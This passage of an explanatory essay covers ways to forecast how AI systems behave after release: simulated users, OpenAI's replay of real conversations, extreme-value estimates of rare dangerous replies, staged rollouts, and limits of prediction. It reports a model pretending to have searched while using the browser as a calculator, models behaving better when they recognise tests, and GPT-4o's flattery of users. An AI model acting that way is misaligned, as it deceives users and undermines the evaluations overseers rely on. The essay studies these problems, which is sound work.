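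Only 22% of the simulated customers wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 89% of real customers. Even so, the simulation ranked four versions of an older agent in the same order as real conversations did, except that it swapped the middle two. This is limited evidence, because a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulation without Snowglobe's planning ranked the best version last.

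The simulation was probably most useful for finding specific faults. The replacement model at first failed to look up information correctly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Nubank reduced these failures by rewriting the instructions before deploying the new model, which later did well with customers. But the simulation did not predict the 36.69-point rise in satisfaction, and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to real ones. Customers asking about a lost card may be easier to imitate than patients describing a strange pain.

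### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can forecast how a new model will behave by testing it on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools were used. The rate of each kind in these replies is the forecast for its rate in real use. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

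Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, when the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older test of difficult prompts also covers, the replay was right 92% of the time, while the older test was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

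These replays are also harder for models to recognise as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and its rate for replays was close to that 5%.

The team compared the replay with a very simple reference-class forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 others, and it was not significantly better overall. Developers can't know in advance which kinds will change, so they should probably look at both forecasts and investigate where the two differ.

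The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from technical differences between the test setup and ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

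Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but were still accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones.

A replay contains only what people said to the old model, so it misses any new uses the new model attracts and any change in how people respond to it. A replay also reveals a problem only if someone recognises the bad replies. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a replay would have produced plenty of flattering replies, but OpenAI had no release test that would have counted them. The method now includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have found calculator hacking before release, though that is the only success of this kind so far. Finally, the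 forecast covers only the model's reply, and many of the people in the Oxford trial made mistakes after reading one.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

By the 3/n rule, a test of 1,000 questions with no dangerous replies can't rule out dangerous replies to some of the billion questions that a popular chatbot may get. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same questions by measuring how close each one came to producing a dangerous reply.

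For each question, they estimate the probability p that the model gives such a reply, either by asking it many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores the following relation should roughly hold:

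ln(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n questions, the most dangerous one should be about where the share is 1/n. Putting ln(1/n) on the left and solving gives:

highest score among n questions ≈ −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% have a p of at least 0.01% and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. These two values of p have scores of −2.22 and −1.93. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through just these two points, which gives an a of about −8.0 and a b of about −22.4.

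| Number of questions | Highest expected score | Chance that the riskiest question gets a dangerous reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Yet among a million such questions, there should be one that gets a dangerous reply about once in every 18 attempts. The chance of at least one dangerous reply across all the questions can be much higher, because the small risks from each question add up.

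Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. Their forecasts of the riskiest question's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, because the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

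A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is too imprecise for planning a hospital's staffing but can be good enough for a safety decision. If the forecast is one dangerous reply a week and the developer would accept at most one in a thousand years, an error of that size would not change the decision.

The method assumes that the questions people ask after release are like those in the test. Attackers break this assumption by changing their questions until one works. The ten highest scores can also differ between samples of questions. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was a thousandfold, far less than the step from a test to a billion questions. The developer also has to name the dangerous behaviour before measuring how likely it is.

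### Gradual release with a way back

A company can also rely less on forecasts by releasing a system to a few people first, watching the results, and then either expanding the release or withdrawing it. It still has to predict how quickly it would notice a problem and how much harm would happen by then.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 10,000 includes a seriously harmful reply. An update that doubles that rate would cause 1,000 extra harmful replies on the first day if everyone got it, but only 10 if it reached 1% of conversations.

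The smaller release still produces enough data to detect the increase. Among 100,000 conversations, the company would expect 10 harmful replies at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it stops the release whenever it counts 16 or more, it will catch the doubled rate about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. At a release of 0.1%, it would expect 1 harmful reply at the old rate and 2 at the new one, and would need more than a week to collect the same amount of data.

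This works well for harm that appears quickly, that the company is measuring, and that it can undo. The early trial of the flattering GPT-4o didn't reveal the problem because OpenAI was measuring users' ratings rather than how much the model flattered them.

Some harm appears only at full scale. In the earlier example of a power cut, Waymo could have expanded from 30 cars to 100 without seeing any sign of the jam that 300 would cause. Other harm develops too slowly for a short period of monitoring to detect. Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish how well people do with a tool from how well they do without it after months of using it. Some of their cases involve students or programmers whose own skills may have suffered, but two weeks of monitoring would show only that these people were working faster.

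A deployment can also become hard or impossible to reverse. After a year, a hospital may find that its nurses are out of practice at sorting patients themselves, and the users who lost GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 felt harmed by the change. A company that relies on being able to withdraw a tool should therefore test this early, for example by switching the tool off for one day a month.

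### Whether more information would be enough

All these methods assume that forecasts fail because information is missing. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that in some fields people could never get the missing information. In his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, he distinguished between predicting a pattern and predicting a particular event. The theory of evolution, for example, can't predict which species will appear next, but it does predict a pattern that people can test, since it would be refuted if horses started giving birth to foals with wings.

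In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that economists can measure only some of what matters, and warned against preferring a theory just because it deals with the measurable part. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this limit on measurement the data problem and finds a separate theory problem in Hayek's work. A forecaster has a data problem if they know that nurses' trust in a tool matters but can't measure it in advance. They have a theory problem if their model leaves out something important, which even perfect data wouldn't fix.

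Pattern predictions can help a hospital decide what to check before it buys software. Before LungIMPACT, a forecaster could have predicted that faster X-ray reports would do little for patients if the wait for a CT scan stayed the same. A hospital with that prediction would know to check its CT capacity first, even without an estimate in days.

An experiment with pop songs suggests a limit on forecasting that no amount of information would remove. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often others in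 their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, and every download count started at zero.

The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. To check whether this was just chance, the researchers repeatedly split the group that saw no counts into two halves of about 700 people, roughly the size of one world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two halves. In a second round, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more prominent, and the differences between worlds grew. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

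A simple model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks one with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After one listener, the leader has two thirds of the downloads and is twice as likely as the other song to be picked next. In the long run, a song's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%. Even a forecaster who knows the songs and the rule perfectly can predict only that each song will get half the downloads on average.

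Salganik and colleagues conclude that this kind of unpredictability "cannot be eliminated simply by knowing more" about the songs or the listeners. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers secretly reversed the songs' popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not come to match the reversed rankings.

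People probably copy each other in some AI deployments too. Whether nurses keep using a triage tool may depend on what the first few to try it tell the others, so two similar hospitals could end up with opposite habits. At the clinics in Kenya, having respected colleagues explain the tool seems to have helped. But the song experiment is of little use for forecasting failures that don't involve copying, such as when someone misreads a chatbot's advice at home or a robotaxi has to wait for a remote worker.

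For many failures, the simpler explanation is that nobody ran the right test. One system that Mondal and Bhardwaj discuss was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their costs instead and enrolled too few Black patients. Its developers could have compared its predictions with how ill the patients were. Waymo could have calculated how many requests its remote staff could answer. Neither test required a new theory or a perfect description of the world.

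This view benefits from hindsight. Suppose that before a deployment, planners can list 200 things that might go wrong but can afford to test only 20. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of including the one that matters. They can do better by starting with failures that would be severe or that have already happened elsewhere. The argument is therefore strongest for obvious questions, such as whether patients understand a chatbot's advice, and weakest for outcomes such as the closure of decomp.dev, which depended on how one person felt about a leaderboard.

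Researchers could measure how much each kind of uncertainty matters by repeating the song experiment with a real AI tool. They would give the tool to 40 similar clinics, record everything they could about each clinic beforehand, and let staff in half the clinics see how much their colleagues use it. If the recorded facts explain most of the differences in results, forecasters mainly need better data. If clinics that looked alike beforehand end up with different results, and the differences are larger where staff can see their colleagues' use, better data on each clinic would have helped much less.
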